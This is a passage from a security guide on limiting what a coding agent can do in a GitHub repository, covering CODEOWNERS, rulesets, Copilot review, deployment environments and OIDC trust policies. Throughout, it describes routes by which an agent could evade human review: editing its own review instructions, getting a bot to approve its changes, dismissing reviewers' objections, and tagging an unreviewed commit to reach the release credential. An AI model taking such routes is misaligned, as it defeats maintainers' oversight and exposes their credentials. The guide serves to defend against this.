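The CODEOWNERS file is part of the repository, so whoever can change it can change whose approval counts. GitHub reads the file from the branch that the pull request will change, so the agent can't name itself as an owner in the pull request that needs approval. But if nobody owns the file, the agent could change it in one pull request and benefit in the next. GitHub's *About code owners* recommends keeping the file in the `.github` directory and giving that whole directory an owner. GitHub looks there first, so nobody can override the file by adding another copy elsewhere.

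Administrators can instead use the newer "Required reviewers" setting to name up to 15 teams and the files each must approve. The list is in the ruleset rather than in a file, so a merged pull request cannot change it. The setting is the better choice for workflow files in an organisation's repository, but repositories in personal accounts can't use it because they have no teams.

Both methods protect only the merge, and by then a workflow may already have run the changed files from the agent's branch.

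### Limits on file paths

A push ruleset can act earlier by checking every push, whatever the branch, and rejecting commits that change any of up to 200 listed paths. The agent's token already lacks permission to change workflow files, so a push ruleset is more useful for protecting the scripts that those workflows call. The team would list the scripts' directory and put the people who maintain the scripts on the bypass list.

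GitHub offers push rulesets only for private and internal repositories, starting with the Team plan. Public open-source projects can't use them, even though they take in more text from strangers than most projects do. Push rulesets also apply to every fork of the repository.

Path limits also can't cover everything a workflow runs, because a coding agent needs to edit the program and its tests.

### Whose approval counts

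GitHub doesn't let the account that opened a pull request approve it. But an agent that controls or can influence a second account can open the pull request with one account and get it approved by the other.

A workflow's own token may serve as a second account that approves the agent's changes. GitHub has a setting that lets workflows create and approve pull requests. In *Protect the repository hosting your GitHub Action (2026)*, Houwing advises against enabling it without a reviewed reason. With the setting on, a script the agent has edited could approve the agent's own change if it runs in a job whose token can write to pull requests. The log would show the agent as the author and GitHub's Actions bot as the reviewer, although the agent was behind both.

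The reviewer may be another agent. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a preview in which Copilot's approval can count towards the required number of approvals. The feature is off by default, and a repository administrator who turns it on can limit it to certain file paths. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests by bots, including its own coding agent.

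Copilot takes its review instructions from the branch under review, so that developers can test changes to the instructions before merging them (GitHub). This also lets an agent edit the instructions used to review its own changes. If a team wants Copilot approvals to count at all, it should count them only for changes to files such as documentation, and not for changes to instruction files, build scripts or workflows.

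Even without this problem, review by a second agent is a weaker check than it seems, because text that misleads the agent writing the code may also mislead the agent reviewing it, especially if both use the same model. A reviewing agent is still good at finding bugs, and a team can use its comments without counting its approval.

The safest way to require human review is to make a team of people the code owner of every file. A bot's approval may still count towards the required number of approvals, but it won't meet the code owner requirement unless someone adds the bot to the team.

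When a developer asks an agent running as a GitHub App to write code, GitHub records the App as the pull request's author, so the developer can approve it. If only one approval is required, no one else has to review the code. If the agent used the developer's own token, the developer would be the author and couldn't approve the pull request. Giving the agent its own identity makes the log clearer but removes this protection.

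Whether the person who gave the agent its task should be able to approve its pull request depends on why the team requires approval. If the purpose is to have a person read what a model wrote, that person's approval is enough. If it's to stop any one person from changing `main` alone, the team could require two approvals, although the rule would then also apply to pull requests that people write themselves. Or it could add a required check that fails when the only approver is the person who gave the agent its task. Anyone with write access can normally set a check's result, so the ruleset should accept this result only from the App that performs the check.

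A reviewer can also block a pull request by requesting changes. According to Main Branch, anyone with write access could dismiss such a review until July 2026. GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) announced a setting that limits dismissal to chosen users, teams and Apps. Branch protection rules already had a similar option. Without the restriction, an agent might dismiss a reviewer's objection to finish its task.

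### GitHub's limits on Copilot

GitHub restricts its own coding agent, now called Copilot cloud agent, more tightly than it restricts other agents by default. Copilot can push to only one branch per task, normally a new one whose name starts with `copilot/`. If someone mentions Copilot on an existing pull request, it can push to that pull request's branch instead. It can't run `git push` itself, approve or merge pull requests, or mark its own pull requests as ready for review.

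The person who asked Copilot for a pull request can approve it, but GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that this approval won't count towards the required number of approvals. For automations, which start Copilot on a schedule or after an event, GitHub treats the person who created the automation as the requester, and that person can't approve the resulting pull requests.

A team that uses another agent can only approximate these limits with rulesets. A ruleset can confine an agent to branches with a prefix such as `agent/`, but the agent can still overwrite branches from its earlier tasks. That is usually acceptable, since a person has to approve anything from those branches before it reaches `main`. Two agents that share a prefix can also overwrite each other's work, so each agent should have its own prefix.

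### The rulesets for the running example

The team needs two rulesets. The first confines the agent to its prefix, and the second protects `main` from everyone.

```
Ruleset 1: agent boundary
targets:  all branches except agent/**/*
rules:    restrict creations, updates and deletions
bypass:   the "people" team and the other bot, both exempt

Ruleset 2: main
targets:  main
rules:    restrict deletions
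          block force pushes
          require a pull request with one approval
          dismiss stale approvals
          require approval of the latest push
          require code owners' review
          only maintainers can dismiss reviews
bypass:   nobody
```

The `people` team has 13 members: the administrator, the three maintainers and the nine contributors. The CODEOWNERS file in `.github` gives them every file by default, but reserves the automation and build scripts for a smaller team made up of the maintainers and the administrator:

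```
*           @example/people
/.github/   @example/maintainers
/scripts/   @example/maintainers
```

The agent can now push to `agent/fix-typo`, which neither ruleset covers. It can't push to `main` or to a contributor's branch, so it can't add a commit to someone else's pull request. The first ruleset should also prevent the agent from merging an approved pull request, because a merge updates `main`. The team should test this with a trivial change. The first ruleset doesn't stop contributors from pushing directly to `main`, but the second does.

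The exempt mode suits the first ruleset. That ruleset restricts updates, so only identities on the bypass list can push. In the "always allow" mode, GitHub could record a bypass for every ordinary push by a person, which would make the few bypasses that matter hard to find.

If the second bypass list is empty, the administrator has to change the ruleset before pushing an urgent fix. A team of this size should rarely need to do that. A larger team might let a few people bypass the rules through pull requests only, and check each bypass.

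### Common errors

Suppose the other bot in the example updates the version number in a file before each release. It used to push this change straight to `main`, but the second ruleset now blocks the push. The quickest fix is to add the bot to that ruleset's bypass list, but GitHub can't limit the bypass to the version file. The bot, or anyone who steals its token, could then push any change to `main` without review.

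The "pull requests only" mode would leave a clearer record but still wouldn't require a reviewer. It's better for the bot to open a pull request that a person approves, or for the build to take the version number from the release tag so that the bot doesn't have to commit anything.

Some teams put Copilot on a bypass list because it could not sign its commits, which kept it from working in repositories that required signatures. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025) offered the bypass as the solution. Copilot has signed its commits since April 2026 (GitHub, *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, 2026), so a team that added it only for this reason can remove it from the list. If the signature rule is in the same ruleset as the review rules, the old bypass also exempts Copilot from review.

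An automated scan may not flag such an entry. Xygeni's *Ineffective GitHub ruleset*, which describes a check in a commercial scanner, calls a bypass legitimate for automation such as a signing bot and recommends removing privileged people from the list. A bypass makes sense for a bot that runs fixed code, but not for an agent whose actions depend on what it reads.

According to GitHub's *Managing rulesets for a repository*, the Rule Insights page shows which actions passed, failed or bypassed the rules. A dashboard, generally available since August 2026, also lists the identities that bypass rules most often (GitHub, 2026). The table shows where to look for common errors.

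| Error | Effect | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| A bot on `main`'s bypass list in "always allow" mode | The bot can push anything to `main` | The bypass list, and bypass events in Rule Insights |
| A bot on the list in exempt mode | The same | The bypass list only |
| The write role on the list | Every account with that role can skip the rules, including the agent's if it is a bot account | The bypass list, and many different names among the bypass events |
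| A ruleset that someone disabled and forgot | None of its rules apply | The ruleset's status in the settings |
| A target pattern such as `release/*` | Branches with another slash in their names have no protection | No ruleset icon beside those branches, unless another ruleset covers them |
| An old branch protection rule that exempts administrators | An agent on an administrator's login can skip it | The "Do not allow bypassing" setting is off |
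| An invalid line in CODEOWNERS | GitHub skips the line, so the owners it names have no say | Errors when someone opens the file, but none in the pull request |

The CODEOWNERS error is easy to miss because the repository otherwise works normally. SSW, a software consultancy, gives the example of a team name on a line by itself, which GitHub reads as a file path with no owner. SSW advises checking GitHub's list of errors after every change to the file and whenever someone leaves the team.

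Teams that compare saved copies of their rulesets to detect changes won't see whether someone has added a bot to the bypass list. An organisation can view a ruleset's history and download earlier versions, but the downloaded file leaves out that list, according to GitHub's *Managing rulesets for repositories in your organization*. A person therefore has to check the list in the settings.

With both rulesets in place, the agent can't change `main` without a person's approval. But neither ruleset covers tags, so both counts are still 15. The release credential is still a repository secret, which GitHub supplies to a job without checking which ref the job came from.

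## Put credentials behind deployment environments

A deployment environment is a named target, such as `production` or `publish`. An administrator stores secrets in it and sets conditions that a job must meet before GitHub releases them, a check that repository secrets lack.

Two recent campaigns show why the check matters. In October 2026, the security company Wiz recovered more than 13,500 branches that attackers had planted through over 850 compromised accounts, each with a workflow that exposed the repository's secrets (Help Net Security, *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign*, 2026). In November, another campaign took secrets and cloud credentials from more than 1,800 repositories, by the security company Aikido's count, partly through workflows on short-lived branches (Help Net Security, *Check your GitHub repos*, 2026). The stolen accounts had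 valid write access, and the secrets weren't restricted to reviewed branches.

Wiz counts environment secrets among those at risk in October. If an environment has no conditions, any job that names it can get its secrets, so moving a credential there adds little protection until someone sets conditions.

### From the start of a job to the secret

In the running example, a release through an environment called `publish` would go like this:

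1. A maintainer pushes the tag `v1.3.0`, and GitHub starts the release workflow as it stands in the tagged commit.
2. GitHub finds that the release job names the `publish` environment.
3. GitHub compares the run's ref, `refs/tags/v1.3.0`, with the branches and tags that the environment allows. If the ref doesn't match, the job fails and the run stops, as GitHub (2021) explained when it introduced the check.
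4. If the ref matches, GitHub holds the job until any timer has run out, a required reviewer has approved and any custom rule has passed.
5. The job starts on a runner and can read the environment's secrets.

Steps 3 and 4 don't apply to a repository secret. Any workflow in the repository can request the secret from any branch, unless the run comes from a fork or Dependabot.

GitHub's server makes these checks before the job runs its first command, so the job's code can't influence them. An agent that can edit the workflow could delete the line that names the environment, but the job would then run without the credential.

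The conditions apply to each job separately. If a test job in the same workflow doesn't name the environment, it starts immediately and gets none of the environment's secrets. A team should therefore name the environment only in the job that needs the credential.

Self-hosted runners can undermine these protections. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* warns that jobs on a team's own runners don't run in an isolated container even if they use an environment, and that environment secrets there need the same care as repository secrets. One variant of the October campaign searched such machines for tokens and keys. Because code from one job can remain on the machine after the job ends, the publishing job should run on a GitHub-hosted runner or on a machine that never runs the agent's code.

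### Which branches and tags can use the environment

GitHub offers three settings for the deployment branch and tag policy, which is the list it checks in step 3.

| Setting | Jobs that pass | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Jobs from any branch or tag | The agent can use the environment from its own branch |
| Protected branches only | Jobs from branches with a branch protection rule | Every branch passes if the repository has no such rules |
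| Selected branches and tags | Jobs from refs that match the listed patterns | Anyone who can create a matching ref passes |

The risk in the second row is easy to overlook after a move to rulesets. GitHub's description of "Protected branches only" mentions branch protection rules but not rulesets. If the description is literally correct, a team that replaces all its branch protection rules with rulesets could open the environment to every branch. The running example has only rulesets, so it shouldn't rely on this setting. A team that already does can test it with a harmless job on a new branch.

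Selected patterns are safer because they don't depend on another system. GitHub keeps branch patterns and tag patterns separate, so a branch pattern `v*` doesn't admit the tag `v1.3.0`. As in rulesets, `*` doesn't match a slash, but the syntax otherwise differs slightly. GitHub's documentation gives `release/*/*` as the environment pattern that covers `release/2.0/hotfix`, and `release/**/*` as the ruleset pattern. A pattern that is too broad causes no error.

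A policy that allows branches by name is only as strong as the rules on who can create branches with those names. Without the example's first ruleset, the agent could create `release/3.0` to satisfy a `release/*` pattern. The ruleset prevents this by confining the agent to branches under `agent/`.

MonaCorp, the fictional company from section 1, completes its setup by letting only `main` use the production environment, requiring code owners to review every merge into `main`, and blocking force pushes. GitHub concludes that the production credential is then available only to workflows on `main` that target the environment, and that using it anywhere else requires a merge the automation team has approved. These rules limit which workflow files can use the credential, but not who can start those workflows.

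### The ref that each event presents

GitHub checks the ref of the workflow run, which is not always the branch someone was working on. In the table, which follows GitHub's list of events, `main` is the default branch.

| Event | Ref that GitHub checks | Does it pass a `main`-only policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Push to a branch or tag | That branch or tag | Only for a push to `main` |
| Pull request opened, updated or reviewed | `refs/pull/NUMBER/merge`, the trial merge | No |
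| Pull request closed by merging | The branch it was merged into | Yes, if that was `main` |
| `pull_request_target` | Default branch | Yes |
| Issue opened, edited or labelled | Default branch | Yes |
| Comment on an issue or pull request | Default branch | Yes |
| Schedule | Default branch | Yes |
| Manual start (`workflow_dispatch`) | The branch or tag that the caller chooses | If the caller chooses `main` |
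| Request from outside (`repository_dispatch`) | Default branch | Yes |
| Another workflow starting or finishing (`workflow_run`) | Default branch | Yes |
| Release published | The release's tag | No |

Suppose the team adds a workflow that starts the agent whenever someone opens an issue. A stranger could then open an issue containing instructions for the agent. GitHub would still run the job on `main`, so the job would satisfy a `main`-only policy just as a maintainer's deployment does. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes a restriction for stored build files. Since June, workflows triggered by events that people without write access can cause, such as issue comments, can read the default branch's cache but not write to it. Environments don't distinguish between triggers in this way.

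The only thing keeping the release credential from this agent is that its workflow doesn't name the `publish` environment. A team could lose that protection by accident if someone stored the agent's language model key there to save time. The agent's job would then have to name `publish` to get the key, and it would meet the environment's ref condition. One more line in the workflow file would give it the release credential too. The model key should have its own environment.

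When the agent pushes to `agent/fix-typo`, a test workflow runs on that branch. If another workflow starts when the tests finish, GitHub runs it on `main`, and it can use secrets even if the test workflow could not. Any workflow that the agent starts with `repository_dispatch` also runs on `main`.

These events let the agent start approved code but not choose what runs (the two powers from section 1). The workflow file comes from `main` and, by default, so does the code. The agent can, however, choose what runs if the job downloads and runs something from the agent's branch, such as a program the test workflow built. For this reason, GitHub advises treating files from another workflow as untrusted data.

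### GitHub's changes for pull requests

Until December 2025, GitHub checked an environment's policy against a pull request's head branch, the one with the proposed changes. The person proposing the changes could often choose that branch's name. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) announced that from 8 December GitHub would instead check the ref on which the run executes. For ordinary pull requests, this is the trial merge's ref, which doesn't match a pattern such as `main` or `release/*`.

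The change stopped some existing jobs from using their environments. GitHub suggested adding a pattern for `refs/pull/NUMBER/merge` or changing the trigger. The wildcard pattern `refs/pull/*/merge` allows every pull request, including the agent's. Jobs triggered by an ordinary pull request run the proposed code, so using that pattern on the `publish` environment would let unreviewed code reach the release credential. The pattern is acceptable on a separate environment that holds only a key for a test site.

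For `pull_request_target` events, GitHub now always takes the workflow file from the default branch and checks that branch against the environment's branch policy. Before the change, someone could open a pull request against an old branch and run a vulnerable workflow that the team had already fixed on `main`. Jobs triggered by this event now pass a `main`-only policy, which is dangerous if they run the pull request's code.

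GitHub also decided to block `pull_request_target` by default in public repositories and, after one postponement, set enforcement for 2 December 2026. According to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, the block doesn't apply to private or internal repositories, and doesn't replace an event policy that a team has already configured. A team with a public repository should check its policy insights, because a workflow that needs this event may have stopped.

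### Reviewers and timers

An administrator can list up to six users or teams as required reviewers for an environment. One approval from any of them is enough, so a longer list makes approval easier to get. Reviewers need only read access to the repository. A release manager can therefore approve releases without being able to push code.

Administrators can also prevent self-review, which stops the user who started a deployment from approving it. GitHub's documentation presents this as a guarantee that more than one person reviews each deployment. But if the agent starts the job under its own identity, the person who asked it to can approve the job, which is the same gap as with the agent's pull requests. If the agent uses a developer's login and that developer is a reviewer, the agent may be able to approve jobs that other people started.

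Reviewers also have to know what they are approving. The release job may run code from any commit that carries a matching tag, so a reviewer should first check that the commit is already on `main`. Reviewers may also start approving out of habit, as people may with an agent's permission prompts. A team that publishes once a week can expect its reviewers to look at each request, but they probably won't if an environment requires thirty approvals a day. In that case, the team should find out which of those jobs need the credential.

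The wait timer delays a job by 1 to 43,200 minutes (30 days). It helps only if someone notices the job and cancels it before the delay ends. In the November campaign, the attacker usually reverted the malicious change within a minute, then deleted the run and its logs. A half-hour timer would have held any job that needed environment secrets, without releasing them, for much longer than that. But the team would still need an alert for unexpected deployments so that someone could cancel the job in time.

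### Overrides and custom rules

By default, administrators can skip an environment's conditions and force a waiting job to proceed. GitHub added this "break glass" override in 2023 for emergencies, but an agent using an administrator's login can also use it to get past the reviewers. An administrator can turn the override off for each environment. As with rulesets, the administrator can still change the settings afterward, but doing so takes a deliberate step.

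Custom deployment protection rules let a GitHub App decide whether a job may proceed. GitHub still describes them as a public preview and suggests using them with monitoring or change management services such as Datadog and ServiceNow. An environment can have at most six protection rules enabled at once.

For a repository with an agent, the most useful custom rule would reject a job unless its commit is already on `main`. None of the built-in conditions checks this. A team would have to write and run the App itself, though, and anyone who took control of the App could approve a release. The extra work makes more sense for an organisation with many repositories and frequent releases than for a small project, where a maintainer can check the commit by hand.

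### What private repositories lack

All of these controls are available in public repositories on every plan. Private repositories on GitHub's free plan don't have environment secrets or a branch and tag policy. The Pro and Team plans add both, but private repositories need GitHub Enterprise for required reviewers, wait timers and custom rules.

So for many companies, the branch and tag policy is the only condition available. Help Net Security reports that GitHub's hold on suspicious runs doesn't cover private repositories, so these companies go without that too. Wiz found planted workflows in private repositories that had run to completion without anyone's approval. On a Team plan, access to the credentials therefore depends on the rules for who can create a matching branch or tag, with no required reviewer as a second check.

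### Access to cloud services with OIDC tokens

A workflow can authenticate to a cloud service without storing a key for it. GitHub issues the job an OIDC token, a signed, short-lived statement of which workflow is running. The job presents the token to the cloud service, which checks the signature and compares the token's contents with a trust policy its administrator wrote. If they match, the service returns temporary credentials. Package registries use the same mechanism for trusted publishing, which section 6 covers.

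Most trust policies check the token's subject, a line of text that identifies the source of the job. These are the default formats for the running example, following GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference*:

```
job on a branch:   repo:example/package:ref:refs/heads/main
job on a tag:      repo:example/package:ref:refs/tags/v1.3.0
pull request:      repo:example/package:pull_request
job that names
an environment:    repo:example/package:environment:publish
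```

When a job names an environment, the environment's name replaces the branch or tag in the token's subject. A trust policy that requires `environment:publish` in the subject therefore can't distinguish `main` from `agent/fix-typo`. If the environment has no branch and tag policy, a job from the agent's branch can name `publish` and present the same subject as a real release. The environment's own settings have to restrict which branches and tags can use it.

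Teams are most likely to get this wrong when they add an environment to an existing setup. Suppose the cloud service accepts only jobs on `main`, and the team adds an environment to require a reviewer. The subject changes, so the service refuses the next deployment. If the team replaces the old subject with the new one in the trust policy, deployments work again, but nothing restricts them to `main`. If the policy accepts both subjects, a job on `main` can leave out the environment and get cloud access without a reviewer. The safe order is to restrict the environment to `main`, add its subject to the trust policy, and then remove the old subject.

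A wildcard that accepts every subject beginning with `repo:example/package:` would let in every branch and pull request. Some trust policies appear to have been similarly broad in the October campaign. Amazon Web Services (AWS) logs showed organisations' own workflows obtaining cloud roles from branches the attackers had planted, so the trust policies for those roles must have accepted unreviewed branches. Wiz suggests searching cloud logs for subjects that contain the planted branches' prefix, but with the default format, that search would miss any job that named an environment.

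#### Add the workflow to the subject

The OIDC token also contains separate fields, called claims, for the ref, the workflow file, the event and the account that started the run. Some cloud services can check these directly. GitHub notes in its secure-use guidance that AWS doesn't support GitHub's custom claims, so a team using AWS has to include the information in the subject, whose format an administrator can change.

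The most useful addition for containing an agent is `job_workflow_ref`, which identifies a reusable workflow, that is, a workflow file that other workflows can call. If the team keeps its deployment workflow in a separate repository that the agent can't write to, the subject could look like this:

```
repo:example/package:environment:publish:job_workflow_ref:
example/automation/.github/workflows/deploy.yml@refs/heads/main
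```

(The subject is a single line, broken here to fit.) The cloud service then gives access only to jobs that run the deployment steps from `main` in the other repository, so the agent can't get that access by writing its own workflow. The agent could still do harm if the deployment workflow runs build scripts from the agent's branch, so the restriction on refs is still needed. GitHub advises setting up the matching condition at the cloud service before changing the subject's format, because jobs may otherwise lose access.

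Repositories created after 15 July 2026 include permanent numbers for the owner and repository in the subject, as in `repo:example@123456/package@456789`. This stops someone who registers an abandoned account name from producing a subject that an old trust policy still accepts. Older repositories can opt in, and renamed or transferred repositories move to the new format automatically. After a rename, the team has to update its trust policies. Replacing the name with a wildcard would also stop the resulting error, but it has the drawback described above.

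#### Protect the trust policy

With OIDC, a workflow doesn't need a stored key, but it still has the permissions of the role it assumes. Help Net Security reports that in the November campaign, the attacker's software rewrote an AWS role's trust policy to accept any AWS account. The software also added new identities to applications in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, so workflows in the compromised repository could still sign in after the owners had replaced every token.

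The setup here didn't separate using a cloud role from deciding who may use it. A role for deploying a website needs permission to upload files and perhaps restart a server, but not to edit trust policies or create access keys. If a team suspects misuse, it has to review the trust policies as well as replace its secrets.

### GitHub's plan to bind secrets to workflows

A team can't use an environment to restrict a credential to one particular workflow. It can only list the refs from which a job may come and then control what reaches those refs. In its March 2026 roadmap, GitHub described scoped secrets that an administrator could bind to a branch, an environment, a workflow file or a trusted reusable workflow, so that modified or unexpected workflows would not receive the credential.

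The roadmap plans to separate secret management from write access. Administrators would still be able to manage secrets, and organisations could give others that permission through a dedicated role. GitHub (2025) already lets organisations create custom repository roles with separate permissions to manage secrets and environments. These roles let an organisation delegate the work without making someone a full administrator, but they didn't stop people with write access from managing secrets.

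GitHub aimed to have scoped secrets in public preview by September 2026 at the latest and generally available at around the same time. It aimed to make the new secrets permission generally available by then too. It doesn't seem to have announced either feature by early December. GitHub did release other parts of the roadmap, including workflow execution protections and a public preview of lockfiles for workflow dependencies, which the Main Branch newsletter listed in October. The newsletter's headlines up to 2 November don't mention scoped secrets, though they could easily omit a small preview.

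A team should therefore assume that write access still includes managing secrets and that environments are the main way to restrict a credential. Scoped secrets would simplify the setup if GitHub releases them as described, but the team would still need to review the build scripts that a workflow runs.

### The publishing environment for the running example

The release workflow starts when someone pushes a tag beginning with `v`, so the environment has to accept tags. If the team copied MonaCorp's `main`-only policy, every release would fail at the ref check. The settings are:

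```
Environment: publish
secret:                 the release credential
allowed branches:       none
allowed tags:           v*
required reviewers:     @example/maintainers
prevent self-review:    on
wait timer:             none
administrator override: off
custom rules:           none
```

When one of the four people in the `maintainers` team pushes the tag, another has to approve the job. A timer would add little because the team already has to approve each release, and it would delay urgent security fixes.

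The order of the changes matters, because the old credential works until the team revokes it:

1. Create the environment and set all its conditions.
2. Issue a new release credential and store it only in the environment.
3. Add `environment: publish` to the release job, and merge the change into `main` after review.
4. Publish a small release to confirm that the job waits for approval and then succeeds.
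5. Delete the old repository secret and revoke the old credential at the registry.

Copying the existing credential into the environment doesn't replace step 2. All 15 identities could run code with the old credential, so the team can't rule out that someone has a copy.

The agent can no longer get the credential from a branch. A job from `agent/fix-typo` that references the `publish` environment fails the ref check, and a job that doesn't reference it doesn't receive the credential. The agent can still get the credential through a tag, because no ruleset covers tags. It can put a tag such as `v9.9.9` on its own unreviewed commit, and that tag satisfies the environment's policy.

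If the repository is public or on GitHub Enterprise, the job then waits for one of the four maintainers to approve it. All 15 identities can still start a release job and choose its code, but none can get the credential without approval, except an administrator who changes the settings. A maintainer who approves without checking the commit still lets the agent's code run with the credential. In a private repository on the Team plan, the job doesn't wait, so all 15 identities can still start a release job, choose its code and get the credential.

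## Add checks on who is acting, because branch and tag policies do not

GitHub checks an environment's deployment branch and tag policy against only the ref of the workflow run. If the policy allows `release/*`, a job from `release/2.0` passes whether a maintainer, a new contributor or an agent created that branch. The policy blocks an agent only if another control keeps the agent away from every matching ref.

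### Who can reach an environment

For a ref r, let write(r) be the identities that can create r or move it to another commit, and start(r) the identities that can start a run on r as it stands. The identities that can reach an environment are the union of these groups over all the refs its policy allows:

```
reach(environment) = union of write(r) and start(r),
                     for every ref r that the policy allows
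```

Because this is a union, one weakly protected ref is enough to expose the environment. If a policy allows `main` and `hotfix/*`, strict rules on `main` achieve little when anyone with write access can create `hotfix/test`. The union also includes refs that don't exist yet, and for those, write(r) is everyone who can create r. A team therefore can't work out the union from the repository's current branches.

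The set of people who can start a run on ref r, start(r), is easy to overlook. If the workflow has the `workflow_dispatch` trigger, someone can start a run by hand on an existing branch. GitHub also lets people with write access re-run a workflow for 30 days after the original run. The new run has the same commit and ref, so it passes the policy again and can get the secrets again. For `main` in a public repository, start(r) can include strangers, because a comment on an issue can start a run there.

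An identity that can only start a run can execute approved code with the credential. To execute unreviewed code, it normally also has to put a commit on a matching ref without a review. But some release workflows take a branch name as an input and build that branch. GitHub checks only the ref of the run, so someone could start such a workflow on `release/2.0` and have it build unreviewed code from `agent/fix-typo`. A release workflow should build only the commit its run was started on.

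### The count in a release-branch example

To see how each control changes the count, consider a variant of the running example that publishes from branches instead of tags. The same 15 identities can write to the repository, and the numbers rest on these assumptions:

- The `publish` environment allows `release/*` and has no other conditions. There are no rulesets yet, and `release/1.2` already exists.
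- The release workflow builds the run's own commit. It starts on a push to a matching branch, and people can also start it by hand.
- Both bots have the permissions that section 2 gave the agent, so they can push commits but can't edit workflow files, start workflows by hand or re-run them. No workflow gives their code a token that can.
- The `maintainers` team has four members, including the administrator.

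The table shows how many identities can use each power without anyone else's approval. Each row keeps the settings from the row above unless it changes them.

| Setup | Can start a release job that gets the credential | Can run unreviewed code with the credential |
|---|---|---|
| No rules on `release/*` | 15 | 15 |
| Only maintainers can create matching branches | 15 | 15 |
| Only maintainers can create or update them | 13 | 4 |
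| A maintainer must approve each job, and can approve their own | 4 | 4 |
| Nobody can approve their own job, but administrators can override | 1 | 1 |
| Administrator override off | 0 | 0 |

Restricting branch creation changes nothing here, because all 15 identities can still push to `release/1.2`. The restriction would have worked only if no matching branch existed, and only until the first release.

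Restricting updates as well stops both bots from putting a commit on a matching branch or starting a run on one. The nine contributors can no longer choose the code either, but they can still start the release workflow by hand or re-run it, so 13 people can publish a version that a maintainer put on the branch.

A required reviewer stops the contributors from releasing alone. But if maintainers can approve their own jobs, each of the four can push a commit and publish it without anyone else seeing it. If self-review is prevented, only the administrator can still release alone, because GitHub by default lets administrators force a waiting job to proceed.

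With the override off, nobody can publish alone without first changing the settings. The administrator can still change them, so counting that power makes both values in the last row one.

#### What the zero leaves out

The count is zero only if the two people act independently. The self-review setting checks who started the job, not who wrote the code. A maintainer could push an unreviewed commit to `release/1.2`, ask a contributor to start the workflow by hand, and then approve the job. The contributor may think the request is routine. Of the 78 possible pairs among the 13 people, the 42 that include at least one maintainer can publish unreviewed code this way.

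An agent can take the contributor's place. Suppose the team gives the agent `actions: write` so that it can re-run tests that fail at random. That permission also lets it start the release workflow, so a maintainer could push a commit, tell the agent to start the workflow, and approve the job. Both numbers in the last row would then go back to four.

A team can also lower the table's starting number before it writes any rules. Houwing advises maintainers to give few people and credentials write access, and to take occasional contributions through forks. If six of the nine contributors worked from forks, the table would start at 9 instead of 15.

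### Several identities behind one release

A rule such as "bots may not publish" is ambiguous until the team specifies which identity it applies to. Suppose the agent writes a fix, a contributor merges it, and a maintainer pushes it to `release/1.2`. The release job fails because the registry is down, and another contributor re-runs it the next morning.

| Role | Identity in the example | Source of the name |
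|---|---|---|
| Commit author | The agent | Text from the software that made the commit |
| Pusher of the fix | The agent's App | The token used for the push |
| Merger | A contributor | The login or token used for the merge |
| Original starter of the run (`actor`) | A maintainer | The login or token used for the release push |
| Starter of the re-run (`triggering_actor`) | Another contributor | The login or token used for the re-run |
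| Environment reviewer | A second maintainer | The login used for the approval |

The commit author field is the weakest evidence of who made a change, since it can hold any name. A signature helps because it ties the commit to a key. GitHub, for example, lists its Copilot agent as the author, adds the person who requested the work as co-author, signs the commit and links to the session log in the message. On an unsigned commit, a co-author line is only text, so an agent could credit someone who didn't know about the change.

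In most well-run repositories, a person merges the code, whoever wrote it. A merge into `main` is a push to `main`, so the merger is normally the actor for the run that follows. A check that rejects the agent's App as the actor therefore doesn't block the agent's code once someone has merged it. That is the right result if the merger read the code, but GitHub can't verify that they did.

When someone re-runs a job, GitHub keeps the original `actor` and gives the new run that account's privileges, even if a different person requested the re-run. For example, a job that Dependabot started still gets only Dependabot's restricted access when a person re-runs it. This prevents people from accidentally giving a bot's job more access. But a contributor who re-runs a maintainer's release also gets a run with the maintainer as its actor.

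Some teams add a condition to the workflow file that skips the release job if `github.actor` is the agent. A contributor's re-run of a maintainer's job still passes this check, and anyone who can edit workflow files on the ref can delete the condition. The condition prevents accidents, but teams shouldn't count it as a security boundary.

#### Borrowed and stolen accounts

All of these records except the author field depend on the login or token used, so they can't show whether a person or an agent used it. If each of the 13 people in the example runs an agent on their laptop with their own login, there are still 15 identities but 28 possible actors. A rule that allows only maintainers also allows their agents.

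Copilot's automations can make it unclear who is responsible for a change, even without a borrowed token, because GitHub attributes an automation's pull requests and pushes to the person who created the automation. That person may have set up the schedule months ago and not know about today's run. GitHub's main protection against strangers is that automations, by default, ignore events from users without write access.

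The attack on `tj-actions/changed-files` from section 2 used such a borrowed identity. Houwing traces it to an earlier compromise of another action, `reviewdog/action-setup`, which most likely exposed the bot's personal access token. An actor rule that allowed the bot would also have allowed the attacker.

### Checks on the ref and the environment

A ruleset whose bypass list names people is still the best first step. It reduces write(r), which removed the agent from both columns in the table. But it does not change start(r), so the contributors could still start releases.

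The required reviewers setting checks a different identity, the approver's. It is the only built-in control that requires a new decision for each release, but the 42 pairs show that this decision may provide little protection if the reviewer looks only at who started the job.

#### Custom rules and OIDC conditions

Besides checking that the commit is already on `main`, a custom deployment protection rule could look at several identities together. Before it lets a release job proceed, the team's App could check that:

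1. The `actor` and the `triggering_actor` are both on a list of people who may release.
2. Someone other than the commit's author approved the pull request that brought it in.
3. The environment's reviewer did not push the commit.

The last check would stop a maintainer from approving their own code after asking someone else to start the job. The App would have to get the reviewer's name from GitHub's record of the approval, so the team should test whether that record is available by the time the rule runs. The team should also set the App to reject a job when it can't get the name. A small team could instead give its reviewers these checks as written instructions.

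A cloud service can use the OIDC token to check the actor. The token contains the account's name and its permanent number, and the number is safer to check. Unlike the others, this check is controlled by the cloud administrator, so a repository administrator can't remove it by changing the environment.

However, the actor in the token is normally the account that started the original run. A contributor who re-runs a maintainer's job should therefore be able to get cloud access under a condition that names only maintainers. The condition also doesn't stop a maintainer's agent that pushes with the maintainer's login. It is a useful extra restriction on a deployment role, but it doesn't replace a condition on the ref or the environment.

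### Workflow execution protections

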